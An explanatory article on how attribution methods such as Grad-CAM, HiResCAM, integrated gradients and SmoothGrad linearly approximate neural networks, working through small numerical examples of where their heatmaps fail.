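# Linear approximations in neural network attribution: what Grad-CAM and related methods leave out

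## What does an attribution method claim about a network?

An attribution method scores each part of a neural network's input by how much it contributed to one of the network's outputs. If a network labels a photograph "boat", the parts are pixels or patches of pixels, and the scores can be drawn over the photograph as a coloured heatmap. In a text, the parts are words or pieces of words. Engineers use the scores to check whether a classifier relies on the boat or on the water around it. A doctor might want to see which region of a scan led to the network's diagnosis.

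*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. A function F represents the network, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is an input, and x′ is a baseline, a reference input that stands for absence (for images, the paper proposes a black one). An attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to the baseline. The definition doesn't specify what "contribution" means, and much of the dispute about heatmaps is over its meaning.

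Researchers also score a network's internal components, such as single neurons or whole layers, and the examples in its training data. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that these lines of work differ far more in what they score than in how they score it. In each, researchers perturb something and observe the output, take a gradient, or fit a linear model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) finds that every attribution method in its overview uses some form of linear model, because people can easily understand a weighted sum. Grad-CAM, a widely used method for image classifiers, uses a linear approximation only for the later layers. The textbook leaves open whether every reasonable method must rely on linearity.

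### Linear steps and nonlinear ones

A network is a chain of simple steps. In a linear step, each unit takes a weighted sum of the units before it and adds a constant, the bias, so zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ. A nonlinear step then transforms the result. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. Without nonlinear steps, a network of any depth would be equivalent to a single linear step, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

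Researchers devised most of the early heatmap methods for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of values, its feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Applying a filter is also a linear step. Max pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, is nonlinear. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses a network typical of its time, with five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256, followed by fully connected layers that output 1,000 class scores, or logits, one per class. A last nonlinear step, the softmax, converts each score S_c into a probability P_c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ).

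Attribution methods usually explain the class score, not the probability. Simonyan and colleagues generated images that maximised a class's score rather than its probability, because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. The probability also barely changes when one score is far above the others. With two classes whose scores differ by 10, the favoured class has a probability of about 0.99995, and raising its score by another unit adds only 0.00003.

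The gradient of a class score gives, for each input, how fast the score rises as that input increases and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all of these rates in one backward pass through the network. At a linear step, the pass multiplies by the weights. At a ReLU, it continues only if the unit's input was positive, and at a max-pooling step, it continues only to the position that held the largest value. For a given image, the gradient therefore gives the weights of the linear network that results from fixing which ReLUs are on and which positions max-pooling selects.

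### The Taylor approximation and what it drops

If the class score were a weighted sum of pixels, the weights would be the explanation. Simonyan and colleagues begin from this case, observe that the score of a deep network is "a highly non-linear function" of the image, and put a linear function in its place near the image in question. The tool is Taylor's expansion. For a smooth function f, an input x and a change d,

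f(x + d) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·d + ½ dᵀH d + higher terms.

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient at x, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the input changes. A gradient-based explanation keeps only the first two terms on the right. It therefore omits curvature, which is how an input's effect changes with its own value (the diagonal entries of H) and with the values of other inputs (the off-diagonal entries).

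The error from dropping the higher-order terms depends on the size of the input change d. Take f(x) = x² at x = 3, where the gradient is 6. For d = 0.1, the linear estimate of the change in f is 0.6 and the true change is 0.61. For d = −3, which sets the input to zero, the estimate is −18 and the true change is −9. The second-order term, ½ · 2 · (−3)² = 9, accounts for the whole difference.

A ReLU network, by contrast, is exactly linear as long as no switch flips, so H is zero. The whole error comes from crossing into a region where some switches have a different setting. Derivatives at x, of any order, don't determine how near the next crossing is or what the slope is beyond it.

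### Gradient saliency and gradient × input

The simplest method, gradient saliency, uses the gradient directly. Simonyan and colleagues compute the gradient for the top-scoring class and give each pixel the largest absolute value among its colour channels. This requires a single backward pass. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that taking the absolute value makes it impossible to tell evidence for the class from evidence against it.

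Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, multiply each gradient entry by the corresponding input value, which gives xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Their reason comes from the expansion above. Setting d = −x takes the whole input to zero, and the linear estimate of the resulting drop, f(x) − f(0), is the sum of these products. Gradient × input therefore has a baseline of zero, even when it isn't stated.

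Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to show how far the two methods can differ. Suppose capital in ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds more to C if it goes into the second. But if someone has invested $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. Both rankings are correct, because one measures the effect of an extra dollar and the other measures each investment's share of the total. Neither involves any approximation here, since the model is linear.

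*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) shows that in a ReLU network without biases, the gradient × input scores add up exactly to the output, with no higher-order terms left over. Individual scores can still misestimate the effect of their inputs. For example, f = max(0, x₁ − x₂) outputs 2 when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and the scores are 3 and −1. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 2, not 3, because the ReLU switches off once x₁ falls below 1.

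### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable network on which the gradient fails completely:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The output is 0 at the baseline x = 0, rises with slope 1 until it reaches 1 at x = 1, and stays there. Moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1, and since x is the only input, it accounts for the whole change. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0 because the function has levelled off, which is called saturation. Gradient saliency therefore gives x a score of 0, as does gradient × input, since 2 × 0 = 0.

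Taking the gradient at the other end, x = 0, does not help. The slope there is 1, so a step of 2 gives an estimate of 2, but the true change is 1. Adding the second-order term does not help either, because the second derivative is zero at both ends. The slope changes only at the kink at x = 1, and the derivatives at the end points do not reflect that change.

Gradient × input can also overstate an input's effect. In max(0, x − 10), an input of 11 gives an output of 1, but gradient × input scores the input at 11. Setting the input to zero lowers the output by only 1; the other 10 units of the score offset the bias of −10. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) warns that gradient × input can place misleading importance on bias terms.

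This can happen in many places in a larger network. A ReLU that is off passes no gradient back, even if its being off is what changed the output. Shrikumar and colleagues draw a small network whose output falls from 0.5 at the reference input to 0.1 at the actual one, with a gradient of zero for both inputs. Sigmoid and tanh units have a similar problem because they flatten out at both ends, where their gradients approach zero. In the same paper, a network learned to recognise DNA sequences that contain both of the patterns GATA and CAGATG. Gradient × input missed GATA in the sequence that the paper plots, even though the training task required both patterns. One sequence cannot show how often this happens.

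### Three questions put to one heatmap

Someone who sees a red patch on a heatmap may take it to mean that slightly changing those pixels would alter the score. Gradient saliency measures this accurately if the change is small enough. For a car detector, Montavon and colleagues phrase the question as "what makes this image more/less a car?" and distinguish it from the more basic question of what makes the image a car at all. Sensitivity to small changes is useful for studying some problems, and Ancona and colleagues mention adversarial perturbations, which are tiny alterations to an image that severely disrupt a classifier's output.

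Probably more often, the viewer takes the patch to mean that the network would have answered differently without it. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) tests this directly by covering portions of an image and measuring the classifier's output each time. In the version that Ancona and colleagues use, the score of input i is S(x) − S(x with xᵢ set to 0), which involves no linear approximation. The method requires a separate run of the network for every part, and some variants need hours for a single image. The result also depends on how much is removed at once. In one of Ancona and colleagues' examples, the heatmap centred on the main subject only when the grey patches were large.

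Removal also has a problem, because a network has no input that means "nothing here", and even a grey or black patch is visual content that can affect the output. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce a case in which researchers blanked out scattered squares of a photograph of a flatworm, and a standard convolutional network then classified the picture as a crossword puzzle. Removal therefore measures the effect of replacing part of an image with a particular baseline, so two people who choose different baselines may get different heatmaps without either having made a mistake.

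A third reading is that the heatmap shows how the network arrived at its answer. Montavon and colleagues disclaim this for the methods in their tutorial, which are meant to provide a functional understanding of the network's behaviour, not a mechanistic understanding of its inner workings. Two networks can behave identically but use different internal steps. For example, one might compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and another as 2·max(0, x) − x. The outputs, gradients and effects of removal are the same for every x. Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give identical scores in such a case, a property they call implementation invariance. This is sensible for assigning credit to inputs, but it means that no method with the property can distinguish the two mechanisms.

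Learning about a network's mechanism requires examining its internal components. One way is activation patching, which replaces an internal value with one from another input. Applying gradients to internal neurons takes less compute, but it has the same limits as other gradient-based attribution. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of work on the inner structure of networks, notes that these gradient-based explanations are only as valid as the local linear approximation they rely on and cannot directly provide causal explanations.

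### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can look convincing even when it is wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. The worst case they describe is a judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending and trusts a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

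Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that shows why user satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. The system draws heatmaps over text, highlighting random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, even though the heatmaps contained no information about how the model worked. They consider asking people to grade explanations no better, because a person able to recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and not need one.

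The early image papers did not always distinguish where an object is from what the network used to classify it. Simonyan and colleagues turned their saliency maps into boxes around objects and entered a localisation contest, with an error of 46.4% against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained without boxes, and it shows that gradients carry information about where objects are, but not that the network relied on those objects. Mucsányi and colleagues object that such a test compares the heatmap with the picture and ignores the model. If a classifier used the background, a good heatmap should highlight it. They call grading heatmaps against human expectations confirmation bias, and they find it in Sundararajan and colleagues' remark that certain results "make intuitive sense". However, Sundararajan and colleagues also warn against scoring heatmaps by object boxes,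 citing an image of a butterfly on a leaf in which the leaf may well have helped the classification.

What a heatmap should be faithful to is less settled than the definition suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. The two networks for the absolute value are a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg also find that heatmaps rely on the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently of one another, which they decline to endorse. Faithfulness also depends on which question the heatmap is supposed to answer. In the saturation example, the gradient of 0 at x = 2 correctly describes the slope there but gives no information about the effect of moving x from 0 to 2.

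Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs than to judge it simply faithful or unfaithful. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can only assess it through proxies whose conclusions vary across tasks and models. Linear approximations are easier to check than most explanations, at least on the question of removal, because one can choose a change d, make it, and compare the network's response with the estimate.

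## How does Grad-CAM simplify a network, and when is its heatmap exact?

Grad-CAM computes its heatmap from the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, not from the pixels. It linearly approximates only the classifier part of the network, meaning the layers between those feature maps and the class score. In some networks the classifier part is already linear, so the approximation is exact.

### Class activation mapping

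Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced Grad-CAM's predecessor, class activation mapping or CAM, for networks of this kind. The last convolutional layer outputs a set of feature maps, each a grid of Z cells. Write Aₖ(p) for the value of map k at cell p. Global average pooling replaces each map by its average, and a single linear layer computes the class score S as a weighted sum of the averages:

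S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σₚ Aₖ(p).

Here wₖ is the weight that links map k to the class. The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so one can add over the maps first and over the cells afterwards:

S = Σₚ M(p), where M(p) = (1/Z) Σₖ wₖAₖ(p).

M, the class activation map, has one number per cell, and the numbers add up to the class score S. Each number is also the exact effect of removing its cell, because setting all the feature maps to zero at cell p lowers S by M(p), whatever the other cells contain. Zhou and colleagues fix the bias of the linear layer at zero, which they report has little or no effect on accuracy. With a bias, the map would add up to the score minus the bias.

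For example, two feature maps of two cells each, (3, 0) and (1, 4), have averages of 1.5 and 2.5. With weights of 4 and −2, the score is 4 × 1.5 − 2 × 2.5 = 1. The class activation map is (5, −4), so the left cell adds 5 to the score and the right cell subtracts 4.

The drawback is that the network must have this design. AlexNet and VGGnet, two standard classifiers of the time, end in several fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before. Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers with a new convolutional layer, average pooling and one linear layer, then trained the result further on 1.3 million images. VGGnet's error rate for its top guess rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and two extra convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%. The maps also explain the altered networks, which may not use the same evidence as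 the originals.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoid the retraining by taking the weights from gradients. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Run the image through the network and take the score S of the class of interest, before the softmax.
2. Backpropagate from S to the chosen feature maps. This gives a gradient gₖ(p) = ∂S/∂Aₖ(p) for every cell of every map.
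3. Average the gradients of each map over its cells, which gives one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ gₖ(p).
4. Add up the maps with these weights: Σₖ αₖAₖ(p).
5. Apply a ReLU to every cell of the sum.
6. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge it to the size of the image by interpolation.

The procedure takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. S can be any output that has a gradient, so the same steps work for networks used to caption images or answer questions about them.

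Every step after the first leaves something out. The gradients in step 2 describe the classifier part only at the current values of the feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues call the weight αₖ "a partial linearization" of the network downstream of those maps. In VGG-16, the network they use most, the classifier part contains three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. If these layers have saturated, a feature map can get a weight near zero even though the class depends on the pattern the map detects.

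Averaging the gradients over positions discards how they differ from one position to another. Part of a classifier might respond to a wheel at the bottom of the picture but not to one at the top, yet αₖ is the same for both.

The ReLU in step 5 discards negative evidence. It turns the map (5, −4) from the example above into (5, 0), which hides that the right cell almost cancelled the left. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative cells probably belong to other classes. When they left the ReLU out, the error in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. That is a good reason to keep the ReLU when drawing boxes around objects, but the negative cells are still part of the score. Reversing the sign of the gradients gives a second map that shows the negative cells, which Selvaraju and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation.

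Rescaling discards a map's absolute magnitude, so the brightest cell of every map looks equally bright. In one experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness to adversarial images, and it may be, since a class's probability can collapse because another class's score has risen. It also means that a bright region isn't evidence that the network gave the class a high probability. In another test, they treated a class as absent if the map's peak fell below a threshold, which requires the magnitude that rescaling removes.

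### Two cells and one linear layer

Averaging the gradients can produce a misleading heatmap even when the classifier part is linear. Suppose one feature map has two cells, (3, 5), followed by a single linear layer with a separate weight for each cell, (4, 0). The score is 4·3 + 0·5 = 12, all of it from the left cell. The gradients equal the weights, so step 2 involves no error. But Grad-CAM averages 4 and 0 to get 2, multiplies the map by 2, and returns (6, 10). The right cell looks more important than the left, although it contributes nothing to the score. The common rescaling that sets the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1 would leave the left cell blank.

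Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, drop the averaging step. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each gradient by the activation in the same cell and then adds over the maps:

H(p) = Σₖ gₖ(p)Aₖ(p).

In the example this gives (4·3, 0·5) = (12, 0), which is correct.

The result holds for every network whose feature maps feed directly into one fully connected layer. Such a layer has a weight wₖ(p) for each cell of each map and a bias b, so

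S = Σₚ Σₖ wₖ(p)Aₖ(p) + b.

Differentiating gives gₖ(p) = wₖ(p), so H(p) = Σₖ wₖ(p)Aₖ(p). The network adds these same terms and b to get its score S, so the heatmap sums to S − b. Setting cell p to zero in all the feature maps lowers the score by exactly H(p), and a cell whose weights are all zero gets a value of zero. The proof requires the feature maps to be the linear layer's inputs, taken after any ReLU or pooling.

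At cell p, Grad-CAM differs from HiResCAM on the same network by Σₖ (αₖ − wₖ(p))Aₖ(p). This difference is zero everywhere if each map has the same weight in all its cells, which global average pooling ensures. With pooling, every cell of map k has the gradient wₖ/Z, so averaging leaves it unchanged and both methods give (1/Z) Σₖ wₖAₖ(p), which is CAM. Draelos and Carin name ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as networks with this design. On these widely used classifiers, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer therefore shows exactly how much each cell contributes to the score, apart from the ReLU and the rescaling. Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling before the two methods could disagree. The exactness also depends on using the last layer, because at an earlier one Grad-CAM also linearises the remaining convolutional layers.

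*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) proves that the error in the two-cell example is common in one type of network without global average pooling. The network has one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights are zero for the lower half of the grid, so the network can't use that half, and random elsewhere. If the convolutional layer has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't blank, including the lower half. Grad-CAM applies the same averaged weights to both halves, and these are as likely to be negative as positive, so the weighted sum at an unused cell is positive about half the time. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, which leaves an average above zero. The theorem covers only untrained networks, but the paper also reports false highlights in a trained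 one.

### Classifier parts with several nonlinear layers

HiResCAM's proof works because each gradient equals a fixed weight. If the classifier part is nonlinear, the gradient changes with the feature maps, and multiplying it by an activation no longer gives that activation's share of the score.

A single nonlinear step is enough to show this. Take the feature map (3, 5) again, but let the network keep only the larger value, so that the score is 5. The gradients are (0, 1), and HiResCAM returns (0, 5). These values add up to the score, but removing the right cell lowers the score by only 2, to 3, because the left cell then becomes the maximum. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and returns (1.5, 2.5), which gives credit to the left cell even though it has no influence on the current score. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of GoogLeNet with this kind of pooling.

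When layers have biases, HiResCAM can get even the sign of a cell's contribution wrong. For example, two ReLUs can compute the score |a − 4| from a cell with value a. At a = 5, the score and the gradient are both 1, so HiResCAM gives the cell a value of 5 and colours it as evidence for the class, even though setting the cell to zero raises the score from 1 to 4. HiResCAM is gradient × input applied to feature maps instead of pixels, so it also shares that method's failure to account for saturation. Draelos and Carin state that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee for networks that end in several fully connected layers, and that they know of no gradient-based method with a class-specific guarantee for every architecture.

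However many nonlinear layers follow, HiResCAM still gives a value of zero to any cell with no path to the score, because the gradient at that cell is zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a modified VGG-16 in which the first fully connected layer's weights for the lower 9 of 14 rows of cells were fixed at zero. HiResCAM left those rows blank even though the classifier part had three layers. Grad-CAM can give such cells nonzero values, because it averages the gradients over all cells and applies that average to every cell.

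A heatmap that is not guaranteed to be exact can still help find a problem that can then be checked another way. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. They then counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The count confirmed the bias in the data, and the retraining showed that correcting it helped. These checks did not require the heatmap to be exact, nor do they prove that it was.

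### From grid cells back to pixels

Even an exact heatmap gives exact values only for the cells of the last feature maps. Each cell can be influenced by a region of the image called its receptive field, which is large in a deep network. VGG-16 uses 3 × 3 filters and halves the size of its grid four times before the last group of convolutional layers, so each cell in the last feature maps has a receptive field of 196 × 196 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. When step 6 enlarges the 14 × 14 map, each cell covers about 16 × 16 pixels. The evidence behind a bright cell may therefore come from an area up to 150 times as large as the one it covers on the heatmap.

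The masked network's classifier part could not use the lower 9 rows of cells, but the cells above them draw on pixels well below their own position. Only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that HiResCAM's enlarged map was blank over the bottom 61%. The map correctly excluded the masked cells, but it also left blank more than a third of the image, where pixels could still affect the score. It would therefore be wrong to assume that the blank area was unused, and no choice of weights would prevent this mistake, because it comes from enlarging the grid.

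Enlarging the map adds no detail. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that the coarse grid is why their maps miss the thin frames of bicycles. Earlier layers have smaller receptive fields and often a finer grid, but the researchers found that maps located objects less well when taken from progressively earlier layers, whose filters detect only local features. Using an earlier layer also leaves more nonlinear steps for the gradient to approximate.

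The Grad-CAM paper proposes Guided Grad-CAM to add detail to the coarse heatmap. It multiplies the enlarged heatmap by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a pixel-level method that passes back only positive gradients. The product shows fine details, such as a cat's stripes, inside the region Grad-CAM highlights. But these details come from a separate calculation, so the product doesn't divide the class score among the pixels.

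### What the variants change

Most of the later methods in this family change only how Grad-CAM computes the weights. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write out the formulas of several of them and find that all except HiResCAM multiply each feature map by a single number. The two-cell example has only one feature map, (3, 5), and any positive weight preserves the ratio of 3 to 5, so every method that uses a single positive weight makes the unused cell look more important.

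*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) addresses a different fault. Grad-CAM averages each feature map's gradients over all its cells, so a map that detects a small region gets a small weight. Suppose three feature maps, each with 80 cells, detect different parts of an object in 15, 4 and 2 cells, with a gradient of 1 where the part occurs and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest part almost vanishes from the heatmap. The same happens when a picture contains several objects of one class and some activate fewer cells. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients, wₖ = Σₚ aₖ(p) · max(0, gₖ(p)). The coefficients aₖ(p) are meant to make small regions count as much as large ones.

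The general formula for aₖ(p) contains second and third derivatives, which might suggest that Grad-CAM++ takes account of the curvature that Grad-CAM ignores. In a ReLU network it doesn't. Chattopadhyay and colleagues pass the class score through an exponential, Y = exp(S), because their derivation requires a smooth function. The second derivative of S itself is zero, so the second and third derivatives of Y are just exp(S)g² and exp(S)g³, where g is the ordinary gradient at the cell. Putting these into the formula gives

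aₖ(p) = g² / (2g² + g³ Σ_q Aₖ(q)) = 1 / (2 + g Σ_q Aₖ(q)) wherever g isn't zero,

in which the sum runs over all the cells q of the map. All the curvature comes from the added exponential. The method still sees the network only through its gradient at one point, and it now ignores negative gradients as well. In the paper's tests, Grad-CAM++ covers objects more completely than Grad-CAM, but that is not evidence of a better approximation to the classifier part.

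XGrad-CAM also averages the gradients, but it weights each cell's gradient in proportion to the activation there. In the two-cell example, the weighted average is 4 · 3/8 + 0 · 5/8 = 1.5, and multiplying it by the activations gives the map (4.5, 7.5), ignoring a constant factor that disappears in the rescaling. The values now add up to 12, the correct score, but most of that total is still in the wrong cell, so a correct sum doesn't show that a method has put the evidence in the right place.

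Two other variants, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM, don't use gradients. Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero, runs the rest of the network, and uses the relative drop in the score as that map's weight. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, uses it as a mask that dims the pixels where the map is low, and derives the weight from the network's score for the masked image. Both measure the response of the nonlinear network itself, so their weights don't vanish when saturation reduces a gradient to zero. However, they need a run of the network for every feature map, often hundreds per image. They also still combine the maps linearly, adding them up as though each affected the score independently of the others. If two maps detect the same pattern and either is enough for the class, removing one changes nothing, so Ablation-CAM gives both a weight of zero.

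LayerCAM comes closest to HiResCAM. It multiplies each activation by the gradient in its own cell, but sets negative gradients to zero first. It therefore returns (12, 0) in the two-cell example. For the earlier pair of maps, (3, 0) and (1, 4), the gradients are 2 and −1, and LayerCAM returns (6, 0) where the exact decomposition is (5, −4). It highlights the correct cell but overstates its value, because it drops the second map's contribution of −1 there, which is evidence against the class. Eigen-CAM uses neither gradients nor the class score. It shows the first principal component of the feature maps, which is their main pattern of variation. This map may outline the most prominent object, but it is the same for every class, so it can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

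### Vision transformers

A vision transformer represents an image with tokens instead of convolutional feature maps. It cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers. A standard model adds a class token, which has no position in the image. In each block of layers, an attention step passes information between the tokens, and a small network then transforms each token separately. After the last block, the classifier uses only the class token.

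To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, researchers have to choose what to use as feature maps, and *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the options. One approach treats each position in the token's list of numbers as a feature map, averages the gradients over the patch tokens, forms the weighted sum, and arranges the patch scores in their original grid, which is 14 × 14 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels and patches of 16 × 16. Another approach starts from the attention weights, which record how strongly the class token draws on each patch, and treats the parallel attention units (heads) as the feature maps. Researchers can also take the weights from the gradient at the class token alone instead of averaging over the patches. Combining these options with the choice of layer gives well over 100 plausible heatmaps for one image and one standard model,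 ViT-B/16. For the paper's example photograph of a terrier, some heatmaps mark the dog, some mark its surroundings, and some look almost inverted.

The last block shows why the choice matters. After its attention step, nothing passes from the patch tokens to the class token, so the gradients at the patches are zero and a map that averages them is nearly blank. Using the gradient at the class token fills the map, but it applies the class token's weights to patch values that no later step uses. As in the two-cell example, a weight that is valid in one place multiplies an activation in another. Wall and colleagues observe that intermediate layers often give more plausible pictures, but this isn't evidence that those layers are more faithful.

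Researchers rarely report which choice they made. Wall and colleagues searched for papers in April 2026 and read 175 that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to a vision transformer. Of these, 101 cited only the original paper or other methods designed for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified an adaptation or explicitly relied on an earlier one, and those 26 used 13 distinct procedures. The heatmap was only an illustration in 135 of the papers, but in 23 it was part of the method, for example to propose an object's outline, so an unreported choice could change the results as well as the figures. The sample comes from a few open-access venues, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

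Models that combine images and text, which account for 54 of the 175 papers, add further options. In some of these models, a cross-attention step links each word to the image patches, so each word can have its own map. Wall and colleagues drew such maps for BLIP, a model that judges whether a caption matches a picture, and found that the choice of word and the choice of layer both substantially changed which region the map highlighted. These maps concern the match between a text and an image, so they needn't agree with a map for an ordinary class score.

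Some vision transformers average their patch tokens instead of using a class token. If one linear layer directly follows the average, swapping the order of the sums divides the class score exactly among the final tokens, as in CAM. But attention has already mixed information from the whole image into every token, so a token's share of the score may depend heavily on patches elsewhere. The shares are therefore tied even less closely to particular pixels than CAM's are.

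## How do other attribution methods deal with nonlinearity?

Grad-CAM takes its gradient at a single setting of the feature maps, which gives the slope there but not how the score changes further away. Other attribution methods average gradients over many points, replace derivatives with rules for dividing the score layer by layer, or run the network on altered inputs. They still return one number per part of the input, so they have to simplify the network in other ways.

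### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to cope with saturation. The method averages each input's gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, then multiplies the average by the change in that input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In the saturation example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average slope is ½ and the score is 2 · ½ = 1, which is the full effect. For max(0, x − 10) at x = 11, the slope is 1 only over the last eleventh of the line, so the score is 11 · 1/11 = 1, whereas gradient × input gave 11.

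The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. F changes along the line at a rate equal to the sum of the gradient entries, each multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and integrating that rate gives the total change.

In practice, a computer adds up the gradients at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. With a baseline of zero and a single point at the input itself, the method is the same as gradient × input. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in F, so if they don't, the sum needs more points.

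The scores depend directly on the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel in the input has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets a score of zero, even if the network recognises an object by its blackness. In the saturation example, a baseline of 1 instead of 0 would give x a score of zero, because the function is flat between 1 and 2. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a class score near zero. Random noise would fit this description as well as a black image, and the only advantage they mention for black is that it may give cleaner pictures of edges.

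The scores also depend on the path. Take F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients assigns it the whole output, and the scores are (1, 0). If the path first raises x₁ to 1 and then x₂ to 3, the output rises only during the second stage, and the scores are (0, 1). Both pairs of scores add up to 1, and setting either input to zero would reduce the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. That condition doesn't cover this example, where the values differ, and they acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

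### SmoothGrad

Heatmaps of raw gradients tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates too sharply to be informative at any one point. They moved in a straight line between two images that a person couldn't tell apart and found that one pixel's gradient changed greatly on the way, although the network classified every image correctly. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image n times and average the gradients:

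M(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + eₖ), with each eₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

With enough samples, SmoothGrad's average gradient is the gradient of a blurred version of the class score, because the order of averaging and differentiating doesn't matter. SmoothGrad is therefore a linear approximation at one point, but to a smoother function. It does little about saturation unless the noise reaches beyond the flat region. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. In the saturation example, where x ranges from 0 to 2, a σ of 20% is 0.4. Only about 0.6% of the noisy copies of x = 2 then fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.006.

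The evidence for SmoothGrad is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues looked at 200 random images and found its maps more coherent than those of integrated gradients or the plain gradient. The maps changed little beyond 50 samples. They call their explanation a conjecture and allow that the sharper maps may have another cause. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites a later analysis by Seo and colleagues, who conclude that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, since averaging over normally distributed noise is a standard way to smooth a function, though 50 samples give only a rough estimate of the average when every pixel is a dimension. A related method, VarGrad, takes the variance of the sampled gradients instead of their mean. It would give every input of a linear model a score of zero, because a linear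 model's gradient is constant.

### DeepLIFT

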